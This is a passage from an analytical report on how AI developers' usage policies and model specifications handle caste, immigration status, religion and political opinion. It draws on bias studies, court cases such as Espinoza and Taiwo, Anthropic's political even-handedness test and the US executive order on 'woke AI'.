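| GPT-5.4-mini | 29.4 | 28.4 | 30.7 | 0.15 |
| Sarvam 105B | 38.3 | 41.5 | 41.1 | 0.09 |

These gaps are large enough to matter to someone negotiating a salary, but they are weak evidence of prejudice against Dalits. The averages ignore direction, so a model that favoured Dalits would score the same as one that favoured Brahmins. For most models the caste gap is also almost identical to the religion and gender gaps, which suggests that much of the variation comes from numbers that shift whenever the prompt changes at all.

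The low consistency scores support the same conclusion, and the caste ranking from Sarvam, an Indian model, was not statistically distinguishable from chance. The two Claude models had smaller gaps but ranked castes more consistently, which fits a mild but real bias better. Nair and colleagues also compared selected pairs of groups, including Brahmins and Dalits, in a way that showed which group received the higher figure. Their clearest consistent result was that several models suggested higher figures for people with no disability than for people with an intellectual disability.

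#### Hiring and marriage

Evidence on caste bias in AI hiring is mixed. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four models 210 résumés for 14 job roles, varying the applicants' names but not their qualifications. Some surnames were associated with India's constitutionally protected castes. They found little or no bias in any of the models. Of two earlier studies they describe, Zaveri and Shah's *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often, while a study of Indian interview transcripts detected no significant effect from changing the name.

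The résumé results are compatible with the strong stereotypes found in the other tests. A résumé contains relevant evidence, and Vedula and colleagues also found little bias when the text supplied an answer. A surname is a weaker signal of caste than the word "Dalit", and a model that doesn't recognise the signal can't discriminate on it. The results are less reassuring when a landlord asks to exclude certain surnames, because the prejudice comes from the user, and the model's failure to recognise the surnames as caste markers would help him.

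Naik and colleagues found a much clearer hierarchy in matchmaking. They took 200 profiles from an Indian matrimonial website, changed the caste and income on each, and asked five models to rate the resulting 5,000 profiles as marriage prospects. The models rated same-caste matches up to about 30 per cent higher than other matches, and ratings fell as the distance between the two castes grew, with an additional penalty for Dalit candidates. When GPT-5-nano took the viewpoint of a Dalit man, for example, it gave Shudra women an average of 5.65 out of 10 and Brahmin women 4.63.

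The prompt partly explains this. It told the model to judge from the viewpoint of someone from "a traditional family", and one of the three ratings was for social acceptance. A model that predicts disapproval of an inter-caste marriage may be describing Indian society accurately. The prediction would do harm if a matchmaking service used it to decide which profiles people see, because that would help keep the castes apart.

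### Whether naming caste changes what models do

Nobody appears to have shown that adding caste to a policy changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic's new wording took effect after the Claude tests described here. A before-and-after comparison would also be hard to interpret, because amending a usage policy doesn't retrain a model, and the next Claude model will differ from the last in many other ways. Because the rule binds customers, the number of accounts warned or closed for caste discrimination would be a more direct measure, but Anthropic does not appear to publish it.

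OpenAI's definition of hate for its moderation classifier already listed caste in 2023, two years before GPT-5 completed fill-in-the-blank sentences with caste stereotypes. Naming caste in one document therefore does not guarantee that the company's other systems will avoid caste bias. The classifier is separate from GPT-5, so these stereotypes are not evidence of how well the classifier detects caste hatred.

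The pay data also allow a rough check of whether Anthropic's discrimination clause affects how Claude treats users. When Nair and colleagues ran their tests, the clause named religion and gender but not caste. Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly the same pay gap for all three, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had a smaller gap for caste than for the other two. If the clause had strongly influenced Claude, one would expect a larger gap for caste. However, the clause governs customers' conduct, so it may never have had much influence on training.

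Studies of prompts come closer to testing whether a written rule works, because the model reads the instruction directly. Vedula and colleagues cut average bias on indirect cues from 0.31 to 0.13 in the eight open-weight models by telling them to be fair and not to rely on stereotypes. Adding five worked examples reduced it to 0.06. Caste bias fell from 0.60 to 0.23 but remained more than four times as high as bias on any other dimension, and Llama-3.3-70B still scored 0.56.

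Instructions had less effect on storytelling. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), which Bali co-wrote, compared more than 7,200 GPT-4 Turbo stories about events such as Indian weddings with census data. The stories featured dominant castes far more often than their share of the population would predict, and prompts that encouraged diversity did not consistently reduce this. Newer models generally follow instructions better than GPT-4 Turbo.

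Developers can also intervene while a model is generating text. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) describes a method that uses a second model to steer the first model's output towards the principles of India's constitution. The method reduced differences between castes in several models, including GPT-2 and GPT-OSS-20B. A company could adopt it whether or not its public policy mentions caste.

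## Immigration status

Governments create immigration statuses and treat people differently because of them, whereas caste has no official role in American or British government. Among the developers' lists compared above, only the one for Microsoft's evaluator names immigration status. Several others name national origin or nationality, and whether those lists protect people for being migrants depends largely on whether either term is read to cover them.

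National origin depends on birthplace or ancestry, while nationality is legal membership of a state. Citizenship usually means the same as nationality, but it can be a fuller form of membership. For example, most people born in American Samoa are US nationals but not US citizens. Immigration status is the permission, if any, under which a non-citizen lives in a country.

Two engineers in Seattle, for example, might both have been born in India and hold Indian passports. One has a green card, which gives her permanent residence, and the other has a temporary visa that depends on her employer. They have the same nationality and national origin but different immigration statuses. If the first becomes an American citizen, her nationality changes, but her national origin is still Indian.

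### Two court cases that separate the traits

In July 1969 Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living lawfully in San Antonio, applied to Farah Manufacturing for a job as a seamstress. Farah rejected her because it did not hire non-citizens. She sued under Title VII, arguing that this was discrimination based on national origin, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her 8–1 in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co., Inc.* (1973). The majority interpreted "national origin" as the country where a person was born or from which their ancestors came. The federal government had barred non-citizens from competing for civil service jobs since 1914, and the majority doubted that Congress meant to forbid private employers from doing the same.

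The makeup of Farah's workforce also weakened her case. People of Mexican ancestry made up more than 96 per cent of the San Antonio division, and the worker who got the job was a citizen with a Spanish surname, so it was hard to argue that Farah was using citizenship to exclude people of Mexican origin. The Court said that Title VII does forbid any citizenship rule that has the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin. The EEOC's regulation, which J. J. Keller (2022) reprints, contains the same prohibition.

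Farah's rule would very probably be unlawful in Britain, where the Equality Act defines race to include nationality. British courts have instead had to decide whether nationality includes immigration status. The question reached the UK Supreme Court in *Taiwo v Olaigbe and another* (2016), brought by two Nigerian women, Ms Taiwo and Ms Onu, who had come to Britain on domestic workers' visas. Their employers took their passports and paid them less than the minimum wage. Ms Taiwo's employers also slapped her, spat at her and underfed her. Ms Onu worked an average of 84 hours a week, and her employers told her she would go to prison if she ran away.

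Both women recovered unpaid wages. At the employment tribunals, Ms Taiwo lost her race discrimination claim, while Ms Onu won hers, along with £30,000 for injury to feelings and aggravated damages. Ms Onu's employers successfully appealed against the discrimination decision.

The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against both women. Lady Hale, who wrote the judgment, found that immigration status could be separated from nationality. Only foreigners can have a precarious immigration status, but many foreigners in Britain have a secure one, and she concluded that these employers would not have treated a foreign worker with secure residence so badly. The employers, who were not British either, had exploited the women's dependence on their visas, and the Equality Act does not list immigration status as a protected characteristic.

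The women's lawyer had cited criminal cases in which English courts interpreted nationality more broadly. One court held that calling a doctor an "immigrant doctor" was enough to show that an assault was racially motivated, and another treated "bloody foreigners" as racial abuse. Lady Hale thought a broad reading was easy to justify in those cases, because the criminal statute recognises that some crimes hurt the victim and society more than others. The Equality Act, by contrast, limits people's freedom to choose whom they do business with, so the line between protected and unprotected traits is crucial.

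The same reasoning could help a developer's reviewers, although they don't have to follow it. They could fairly easily treat an insult to "immigrants" as an insult based on nationality under a hate rule, but they would have more reason to distinguish immigration status from nationality under a discrimination rule.

### Laws that do cover citizenship or immigration status

In 1986, Congress partly filled the gap left by *Espinoza*. A section of the U.S. Code, *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*, forbids employers with more than three employees to discriminate by citizenship status when they hire, fire or recruit. These employers can no longer adopt a citizens-only hiring policy like Farah's unless a law, government contract or similar rule requires it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Understanding the Immigration and Nationality Act's Anti-Discrimination Provision*,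 citizenship status includes a person's current or prior immigration status.

However, this rule protects only US citizens and nationals, refugees, people with asylum and recent permanent residents. Permanent residents generally lose the protection if they do not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. The rule does not cover people on ordinary temporary visas or without permission to work, and it lets an employer prefer a citizen over an equally qualified non-citizen.

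The Immigration and Nationality Act also protects Americans against employers who prefer migrants. Bloomberg Government's *Little-Known Part of Immigration and Nationality Act Packs a Punch* describes a $14 million settlement between Facebook and the Justice and Labor Departments over its visa and green-card practices. The government had accused the company of reserving jobs for temporary visa holders whom it was sponsoring for permanent residence.

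Section 1981, a civil rights statute passed soon after the American Civil War, may go further. It gives "all persons" the same right to make contracts, including employment contracts, as "white citizens". Mrs Espinoza tried to rely on it, but too late for the Supreme Court to consider it. Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether it stops private employers from discriminating against non-citizens. The court covering Texas held in *Bhandari v. First National Bank of Commerce* (1987) that it does not. After Congress amended the statute, the court covering New York held in *Anderson v. Conboy* (1998) that it prohibits such discrimination.

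Section 1981 could therefore help some visa holders whom the 1986 law does not cover. In *Juarez v. Northwestern Mutual* (2014), a federal judge in New York let a man with temporary permission to work sue a company that had turned him away because it hired only citizens and permanent residents. In *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms* (2024), a federal appeals court in California held that the statute also protects US citizens whom an employer rejects in favour of visa holders.

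California's *Civil Code section 51*, known as the Unruh Civil Rights Act, addresses immigration status most directly. It entitles everyone in the state to equal treatment by "all business establishments of every kind whatsoever". It lists national origin, citizenship and immigration status separately, so nobody has to argue that one includes another. It also protects people whom a business wrongly believes to have a particular immigration status.

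The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 600* (2015) added citizenship and immigration status to the Unruh Civil Rights Act, and described the change as declaring existing law. The act allows businesses to check someone's immigration status, and to treat them differently because of it, where federal law requires this. A Californian landlord generally cannot turn away a refugee for being a refugee. The act protects customers and tenants but not employees, so a rejected job applicant would have to rely on a different law. AI developers that serve Californians presumably have to comply with the act too, for instance when they decide who may open an account.

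### Three requests

Suppose three users each make a request to a chatbot. The first wants an essay that describes undocumented migrants as a class as filthy and stupid. The second wants a newspaper article arguing that the government should deport everyone who has overstayed a visa. The third, an American employer, wants a tool that rejects every job applicant who holds a temporary visa. The table gives the most likely result under each developer's wording, assuming the hiring tool is lawful where the employer operates.

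| Document | Degrading essay | Deportation article | Visa filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage policy | Probably a breach, as "hateful behavior" | No breach | Unclear whether it is discrimination; human review needed unless the rule is fixed |
| OpenAI, usage policies | Probably no breach | No breach, unless it is part of a campaign or lobbying | Human review needed |
| OpenAI, Model Spec | Unclear, depends on "etc." | Allowed | Unclear, depends on "etc." |
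| Google, usage policy | Probably a breach, as hatred | No breach | Human supervision needed if the harm is serious |
| Microsoft, code of conduct | Probably a breach, through its test for unlisted traits | Probably no breach | Arguably a breach; human oversight needed |
| SpaceXSI, usage policy | Breach only if "harmful" or "abusive" | No breach | Breach if the tool makes the decision |
| Meta, Llama 4 policy | Unclear, depends on how "harassment" applies to a group | No breach | Breach only if "harmful" |

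#### The degrading essay

Anthropic's and Google's rules against hateful content do not list any traits, so it does not help the first user to point out that immigration status is not listed. That argument could matter under the Model Spec, because users can override its rule against abuse but not its rule against hate.

Google's guidelines for the Gemini app cover the essay if immigration status is a "legally protected characteristic", which depends on the law used. It is one in California, where Google has its headquarters, but not under Title VII or the British Equality Act.

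The user's wording can also determine whether a list applies. If the essay is about "illegals from Mexico", every list that names nationality, national origin or ethnicity arguably applies, even if it doesn't name immigration status.

#### The deportation article

None of these developers bans arguments for stricter immigration policy. Anthropic forbids false or misleading information about policies in political contexts, so a user who asks Claude to invent crime statistics for an article on immigration breaks this rule whichever side the article takes. OpenAI prohibits political campaigning and lobbying, which could cover a leaflet for or against deportation but not an ordinary opinion article. But calling for the deportation of all Somalis, including lawful residents, singles people out by national origin, so Anthropic would probably treat it as promoting discrimination.

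Adding immigration status to Anthropic's discrimination clause could also prohibit the ordinary article arguing for deportation. The clause forbids users to "promote discriminatory practices" against groups because of a protected attribute. Deportation treats people worse because of their immigration status, so the amended clause, read literally, would forbid arguing that the government should enforce its own immigration law. A sensible reviewer would take "discriminatory" to mean unjustified, but would then have to decide whether deportation is justified, which is the question the article addresses. Microsoft's code has a similar problem, since it bans content that "excludes" people because of any trait associated with systemic prejudice, though Microsoft very probably does not apply it to policy arguments.

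#### The visa filter

The third request depends most on the details. Employers may generally ask applicants whether they will need sponsorship for a work visa, according to separate guidance from the U.S. Department of Justice. The 1986 law also does not protect temporary visa holders. An employer who declines to sponsor anyone is therefore fairly safe, but one who rejects people already entitled to work, as in the *Juarez* case, risks a claim under section 1981. New York City's human rights law also protects immigration or citizenship status and applies to hiring, except where other laws require or expressly permit the distinction.

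A small error in the tool can make a lawful filter unlawful. If it rejects all noncitizens, it excludes refugees and recent permanent residents. If it rejects a permanent resident because she once held a student visa, it discriminates by prior immigration status. If it infers who needs a visa from a degree from Hyderabad or a foreign-sounding name, it will probably discriminate by national origin, including against citizens.

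In Britain the filter could be indirect discrimination, meaning a rule that applies to everyone but puts one group at a particular disadvantage. British citizens never need a visa to work there, while many foreigners do. In an earlier case that Lady Hale discussed, the Supreme Court found that a residence requirement indirectly discriminated by nationality because all British nationals could meet it and some foreigners could not. Such a rule is lawful if the employer can show it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. *Taiwo* does not prevent this claim, because the women's lawyer had accepted that their mistreatment was not indirect discrimination.

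Anthropic's requirements of human review and disclosure do not apply when Claude follows "a fixed rule, formula, or algorithm" without exercising judgement about the individual. They therefore cover a tool that weighs an applicant's temporary visa against their experience, but not one that rejects everyone who ticks a box marked "temporary visa". The exemption is reasonable if the aim is to prevent errors by the model, since a fixed rule leaves little room for them, but the rule itself may be discriminatory.

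OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* sets an extra rule for ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks online for the user. The rule bans "discrimination based on protected attributes", a phrase no longer in OpenAI's general usage policies. An employer who has the agent sort applications on a recruitment website may therefore face a stricter rule than one who pastes them into an ordinary chat. The clause does not list the attributes, so it is no clearer about visa status than Anthropic's.

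### Should developers protect immigration status?

One argument for protecting immigration status is that it is often a proxy for ethnicity or national origin. Justice Douglas, the lone dissenter in *Espinoza*, argued that a rule against non-citizens is in practice a preference for people born in the United States. The majority replied that Congress, not the employer, had made it hard for immigrants to become citizens. A rule against non-citizens falls almost entirely on people born outside the United States, though Douglas slightly overstated his point, because children born abroad to American parents can be citizens from birth.

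The proxy argument does not necessarily require a new entry on the list, since the entries for ethnicity and nationality already cover coded insults that a reviewer or classifier recognises. Listing immigration status would mainly remove the need to prove what a short comment means. It would also cover insults to migrants in general, which don't target a single nationality.

The second argument is that migrants are vulnerable, and *Taiwo* supports it more strongly. Ms Taiwo's male employer was a Nigerian of the same Yoruba ethnicity, so no theory about proxies for ethnicity explains what happened to her. A 2015 review for the British government, which Lady Hale cited, gave ten reasons why domestic workers like her were vulnerable. For example, they often did not know their legal rights, they could not claim public funds, and their permission to stay depended on their employers.

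Vulnerability varies widely between statuses, though. Someone with indefinite leave to remain in Britain has most of the security of a citizen, while someone without any permission may be afraid to call the police. The argument also supports a rule against exploitation more clearly than one against insults or hiring preferences. An employer who asked Claude to write messages threatening a domestic worker with arrest would probably breach Anthropic's ban on abusive practices that exploit people's "specific social or economic situation", even though the discrimination clause does not list immigration status.

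Opponents of adding immigration status can answer that it is a legal classification that every country uses. Employers must check it, and officials use it to decide who may receive benefits or remain in the country. Lady Hale made the related point that if Parliament had protected immigration status, it would have had to provide specific defences, because many migrants are not allowed to work or use certain public services. California's legislature wrote such an exception. Most developers' trait lists are a single sentence with no exceptions, so adding "immigration status" could make it unclear whether a policy allows routine uses of a chatbot, such as checking work permits.

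The fact that governments lawfully distinguish people by immigration status does not settle whether content policies should protect it. Governments also set minimum ages for voting and pensions, yet Microsoft's list includes age without much difficulty. Immigration differs because the debate is about whether a group may enter or stay at all. Almost any argument for stricter rules is an argument for treating some migrants worse, and citizens have to be able to make it. A developer that treated such arguments as hateful would be taking one side in an election issue.

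Some unflattering statements about undocumented migrants are true by definition, which is unusual for a group on these lists. Being undocumented means lacking legal permission to be in the country. In the United States, crossing the border illegally is a crime, but overstaying a visa is usually only a civil violation. A model should therefore be able to write that undocumented migrants are in the country unlawfully, and to correct a user who claims that all of them are criminals.

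### Protection only from the severest attacks

A developer or social network can also protect migrants from only the most severe attacks, such as threats of violence and comparisons to vermin, while allowing milder insults and calls for exclusion. Meta's platform rules have taken roughly this approach. Such a rule forbids "undocumented migrants are cockroaches" but allows "undocumented migrants are selfish" and "deport every undocumented migrant".

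This allows nearly all of the policy debate, because people can argue for deportation without comparing migrants to insects. Severe attacks are also easier for reviewers and classifiers to recognise than mild ones. Because the rule covers only speech, it needs no exceptions for employers or immigration officials.

But it also lets users avoid the ban by changing a word. A user who may not call Mexicans selfish can write "migrants" instead, and readers may understand the same thing. Reviewers could prevent some of this by treating the word as a reference to nationality where the context supports it, as the English criminal courts did. They would still need to decide which attacks are severe enough, and the distinction may mean little to a migrant who reads many permitted insults.

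OpenAI could fit such a rule into the Model Spec fairly easily by placing dehumanising statements about migrants under the hate rule and leaving milder insults under the rule against abuse. This rule would not help a refugee looking for a flat or a job. To cover those cases, a developer could follow California by naming immigration status in its discrimination rule and exempting distinctions that the law requires. The policy would then prohibit a landlord from using the model to reject refugees but still allow an employer to use it to check work permits.

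## Religion and political views

Religion appears on every list compared above that names any traits, but political views appear on none, although both are beliefs that people can change. Developers deal with politics mostly through neutrality rules, under which a model should treat opposing viewpoints alike. These rules do little to prevent a model from insulting people for their politics if it would treat the other side the same way.

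### Attacking believers and criticising a religion

Religions make claims about the world and about how people should live, so outsiders will disagree with them, sometimes harshly. A rule against every hostile statement about religion would ban much atheist writing and much of what religions teach about each other. Developers therefore mostly protect a religion's followers rather than the religion itself. An essay arguing that the Quran is not the word of God, or that Catholic teaching on contraception does harm, criticises a doctrine, whereas one that calls Muslims filthy or Catholics stupid attacks people.

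OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) draws this line partly through examples. In one, the model refuses to list reasons for putting Christians in camps and offers instead to discuss concerns about religion's role in public life. In another, the model should agree to write a paragraph condemning "conversion therapy", the attempt to change gay or transgender people's orientation or identity. Some religious groups defend the practice, so the sample paragraph adds that the criticism does not condemn any religion.

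Microsoft's code of conduct also distinguishes believers from their beliefs. It prohibits content that attacks or insults people because of traits such as "religious affiliation", which means membership of a religion, not its doctrine. Anthropic's ban on "hateful behavior" mentions neither believers nor beliefs, so it leaves more to its reviewers' judgment.

The line between criticizing a religion and attacking its followers is hard to apply when criticism moves from one to the other. "Islam teaches violence" is a claim about a religion, but adding "so you can't trust Muslims" attacks about two billion people. In a 2018 newspaper column, Boris Johnson, later Britain's prime minister, wrote that women in face veils looked like letter boxes. He opposed a ban on the veil but also ridiculed the women who wear it, and OpenAI's rule against demeaning language would probably stop a model from writing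 the joke. A joke about a prophet is different because it need not mention believers, even if many of them take it as an insult to themselves.

Countries differ on whether the law should protect religions themselves. The religious hatred offence in England and Wales leaves people free to insult a religion, whereas India's criminal code punishes anyone who does so deliberately and maliciously to outrage its followers' feelings. A satire of a Hindu god could therefore comply with OpenAI's hate rule and still be a crime in India. OpenAI instructs its models to follow local law in local deployments, but when they omit content to comply, they must tell the user what type of content is missing and why.

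### Belief in British and American law

Britain's Equality Act protects "religion or belief", and belief includes philosophical belief. The leading test comes from *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009). Tim Nicholson, head of sustainability at the property company Grainger, claimed that it had made him redundant because of his belief that humans are causing catastrophic climate change. The Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled that such a belief could qualify for protection if it met five conditions:

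- The person genuinely holds it.
- It is a belief, not an opinion or viewpoint based on the information currently available.
- It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
- It has a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance.
- It is worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity, and not in conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

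The test can cover political philosophies. The judge in *Grainger* thought socialism or free-market capitalism might qualify, though support for a party might not. In 2018 an employment tribunal accepted that a belief in Scottish independence qualified.

Maya Forstater initially lost her case on the fifth condition. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, had not renewed her contract as a researcher after she wrote on social media that people cannot change their biological sex. In 2019 an employment tribunal held that her belief was not worthy of respect in a democratic society, because it would lead her to refer to transgender people by their birth sex even when this was degrading. The Employment Appeal Tribunal reversed this in 2021, holding that the condition excludes only beliefs that pose the gravest threats to other people's rights, such as those akin to Nazism or totalitarianism.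 A new tribunal found in 2022 that the think tank had discriminated against her, and she later won about £100,000 in compensation.

The appeal ruling distinguished holding a belief from acting on it, much as developers distinguish a religion from its followers. It did not give people who share Forstater's belief a right to harass transgender colleagues. A model could apply the same distinction by agreeing to write an essay arguing that sex is immutable but refusing to write one that calls transgender people deranged. Many transgender people would say the first essay already denies who they are. Social networks have struggled with the same dispute, as Meta did when it made exceptions for religious and political discourse in 2025.

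Even the lenient version of the fifth condition has excluded some political beliefs. In *Thomas v Surrey and Borders Partnership NHS Foundation Trust* (2024), the Employment Appeal Tribunal denied protection to an English nationalist who believed, among other things, that Muslims should be forcibly deported from Britain.

American federal law is narrower than British law. The EEOC interprets "religion" in Title VII to include moral convictions that a person holds as strongly as others hold religious ones, but not political, social or economic philosophies. An American employee with Forstater's views would probably need to show that those views were part of a religious or comparable moral conviction for Title VII to protect them.

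Most developers' lists also include religion but not belief, but a customer in Britain cannot rely on that omission to discriminate by belief. A London employer who had Claude reject applicants for sharing Forstater's view would usually be breaking the law, and therefore Anthropic's policy too. In a US state with no relevant law, whether the policy prohibited this would depend on the meaning of "protected attributes", which is unclear.

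### Where the law protects political opinion

Some jurisdictions protect political views by name. The District of Columbia's Human Rights Act bans discrimination based on political affiliation in employment, housing, education and public accommodations. It defines affiliation as belonging to or endorsing a political party. A landlord there therefore cannot reject a tenant for being a Republican, but a tenant rejected for opinions that match no party's has a weaker claim.

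Northern Ireland's Fair Employment and Treatment Order of 1998 protects both religious belief and political opinion. Catholics there have mostly been nationalists and Protestants mostly unionists, so if employers could lawfully have rejected nationalists, they could have excluded most Catholics without mentioning religion. The order does not protect opinions that approve of violence for political ends connected with Northern Ireland.

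The EU's Charter prohibits discrimination based on political opinion, but its 2000 directive on equal treatment at work covers only religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. In *WABE* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice distinguished "religion or belief" from political opinion, so an employee dismissed by a private company over party politics generally has to rely on national law.

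*Redfearn v United Kingdom* (2012) illustrates the effect of leaving political opinion out of anti-discrimination law. Arthur Redfearn drove disabled passengers, most of them of Asian origin, for the contractor Serco in Bradford. His supervisor, who was also of Asian origin, had nominated him for an award. In June 2004 Redfearn was elected as a local councillor for the British National Party, a far-right party that then admitted only white members, and Serco dismissed him. He could not claim unfair dismissal because he had worked there for less than a year, and no UK statute protected political opinion outside Northern Ireland.

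Redfearn therefore sued for race discrimination, the nearest ground available. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim because Serco had dismissed him for his party membership, not for being white. The European Court of Human Rights then ruled by four votes to three that Britain had violated his freedom of association by giving him no way to challenge the dismissal. It let the government choose between creating a claim for political discrimination and adding an exception to the one-year rule.

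In 2013 Parliament took the narrower option and let employees claim unfair dismissal from their first day if the main reason was their political opinions or affiliation. The employer can still win by showing that it acted reasonably, and the change does not protect someone who is refused a job or a flat. People who want protection under a developer's list that omits politics are in a similar position to Redfearn, because they have to argue that the hostility was about religion or ethnicity, which is often untrue.

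### How neutrality rules differ from protection

A hate rule forbids attacks on a group, so a reviewer can apply it to a single answer. A neutrality rule concerns how a model treats one viewpoint compared with another, so a reviewer may need to compare two answers to find a breach. For example, a user might ask for an essay calling Conservative voters selfish and foolish. The model should refuse if a hate rule covers political views. Under a neutrality rule alone, it may write the essay if it would write a similar one about Labour voters.

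A model that writes a vivid case for higher taxes and a dull, heavily qualified case for lower ones isn't neutral, even though it insults nobody. In this respect, a neutrality rule resembles an anti-discrimination rule that applies to the model itself. The February 2025 Model Spec included such a rule for demographic traits. *OpenAI* (2025), from the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes its instruction that the model should not show preference based on "protected traits" when it helps users make decisions, unless the law or the context requires it.

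OpenAI published the current version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganising it around five values, including honesty and respect for people's autonomy. OpenAI kept the instruction to approach questions objectively, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one because it thinks someone wants to hear it. If a user mentions going to a gun show, for example, the model should not start arguing against gun control.

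OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec probably left the hate rule largely unchanged. The release note, as reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), mentions changes to "some behavioral defaults" but no changes to rules on hate or protected groups. The blogger thezvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully follow the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

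The October 2025 version explains OpenAI's idea of objectivity in more detail. On a contested question, such as whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, the model should present the strongest arguments for each side without choosing one. It should give each view attention in proportion to how widely accepted and well supported by evidence it is. The model should state plainly that fundamental human rights violations are wrong, for example when asked whether slavery should be legal. Like the fifth condition in *Grainger*, this exception requires someone to decide which views fall outside ordinary disagreement.

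The model should still write one-sided arguments on request, even for an unpopular position. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, and the model should write it while acknowledging the millions of deaths his regime caused. In another, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model should comply even though the user may not know about the instruction. Objectivity is therefore a default that customers can override, unlike the hate rule, which nobody can override.

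OpenAI has one political rule that customers cannot override. The model must not produce content designed to manipulate the political views of specific people or demographic groups, such as a letter to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. It may write a persuasive speech for a candidate if the audience is broad. The rule does not protect people from contempt for their political opinions.

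### Anthropic's test of even-handedness

Developers test for political neutrality with matched prompts, because bias usually becomes visible only when responses are compared. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a model two requests on the same contested topic from opposite political sides. One request might be for an argument that the Democrats' health policy is better, and the other for an argument that the Republicans' is. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, such as persuasive essays, stories and jokes.

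Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of answers on three measures. Even-handedness is whether both answers are equally helpful in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low. The other two measures are how often answers acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses. The table shows the even-handedness scores and whether Anthropic gave each model a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts.

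| Model | Even-handedness (%) | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | No |
| Grok 4 | 96 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89 | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | Yes |

Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal. GPT-5's lower score is hard to interpret because Claude's system prompt included instructions on political balance, and Anthropic found that such prompts can noticeably affect the results. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46 per cent of answers, compared with 35 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34 for Grok 4 and 31 for Llama 4. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9 per cent, and Grok 4 hardly ever did.

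Using a Claude model to grade Claude is an obvious weakness, so Anthropic had other models grade some of the answers as a check. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar exercise. The models grade consistently with each other, but they could still miss the same problems. Claude ranked two competitors above itself, which is mildly reassuring.

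Llama's very low score depends partly on the definition of balance. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, in a check on 250 prompts, the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5, one of the graders, sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Anthropic's definition counts such a pair as a failure, because the other answer made a real argument for its side. Anthropic's published score also doesn't show which side Llama favoured.

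The test mainly covers US politics, looks at only one answer per conversation, and counts every topic equally, however much voters care about it. Anthropic warns that other measures of bias could give quite different results. The models tested are also old now, and OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026.

OpenAI has developed a separate test that measures bias in realistic ChatGPT conversations along several dimensions. The test started with US English and left out answers that rely on web search. OpenAI found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of its earlier models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). The two sets of results are not directly comparable because each company chose its own definition and method.

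Neither test measures whether a model protects people from political hatred. A model that wrote equally vicious essays about Democrats and Republicans could score very well on even-handedness. Anthropic's standards apply only to its own products, and businesses that build on Claude may give it a political perspective if they comply with the usage policy.

### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be factually accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

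The order applies only to federal procurement and allows exceptions for national security systems. A developer can still sell a partisan chatbot to the public, but most developers sell versions of the same models to everyone, so a condition in federal contracts can influence what ordinary users get.

The White House budget office issued the implementing guidance, memorandum M-26-04, on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Agencies must write the two principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. They must also obtain certain items from the vendor, including its acceptable use policy, a description of the model and a way for users to report biased answers. A developer's usage policy has thus become part of the evidence that its model is neutral. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor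 won't fix a breach, the vendor may have to pay for removing the system.

The order still appeared to be in force in early December 2026. No agency appears to have publicly ended a contract for a breach of the neutrality principle, so it is uncertain how strictly agencies will interpret that principle.

Critics object that the order itself is not neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, and includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism under that heading, but gives no conservative examples. The neutrality principle is worded generally and would also forbid a developer to build in hidden conservative judgements, but a vendor deciding what to change first would probably look at the examples. Microsoft's hate rule, for instance, protects traits associated with "systemic prejudice or marginalization", an idea close to those the order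 criticises. However, the order does not forbid hate rules, and an agency would have to read it very broadly to treat a ban on slurs as partisan.

Fortune (2025) presented Anthropic's even-handedness test in the context of the administration's campaign. Political pressure may well explain the timing and prominence of the announcement, but probably not the whole effort. Anthropic had trained Claude on traits related to political balance since early 2024 and had reported tests of political bias since February 2025, five months before the order. OpenAI also committed itself to "intellectual freedom" in February 2025, in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

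### Robby Starbuck's settlement with Meta

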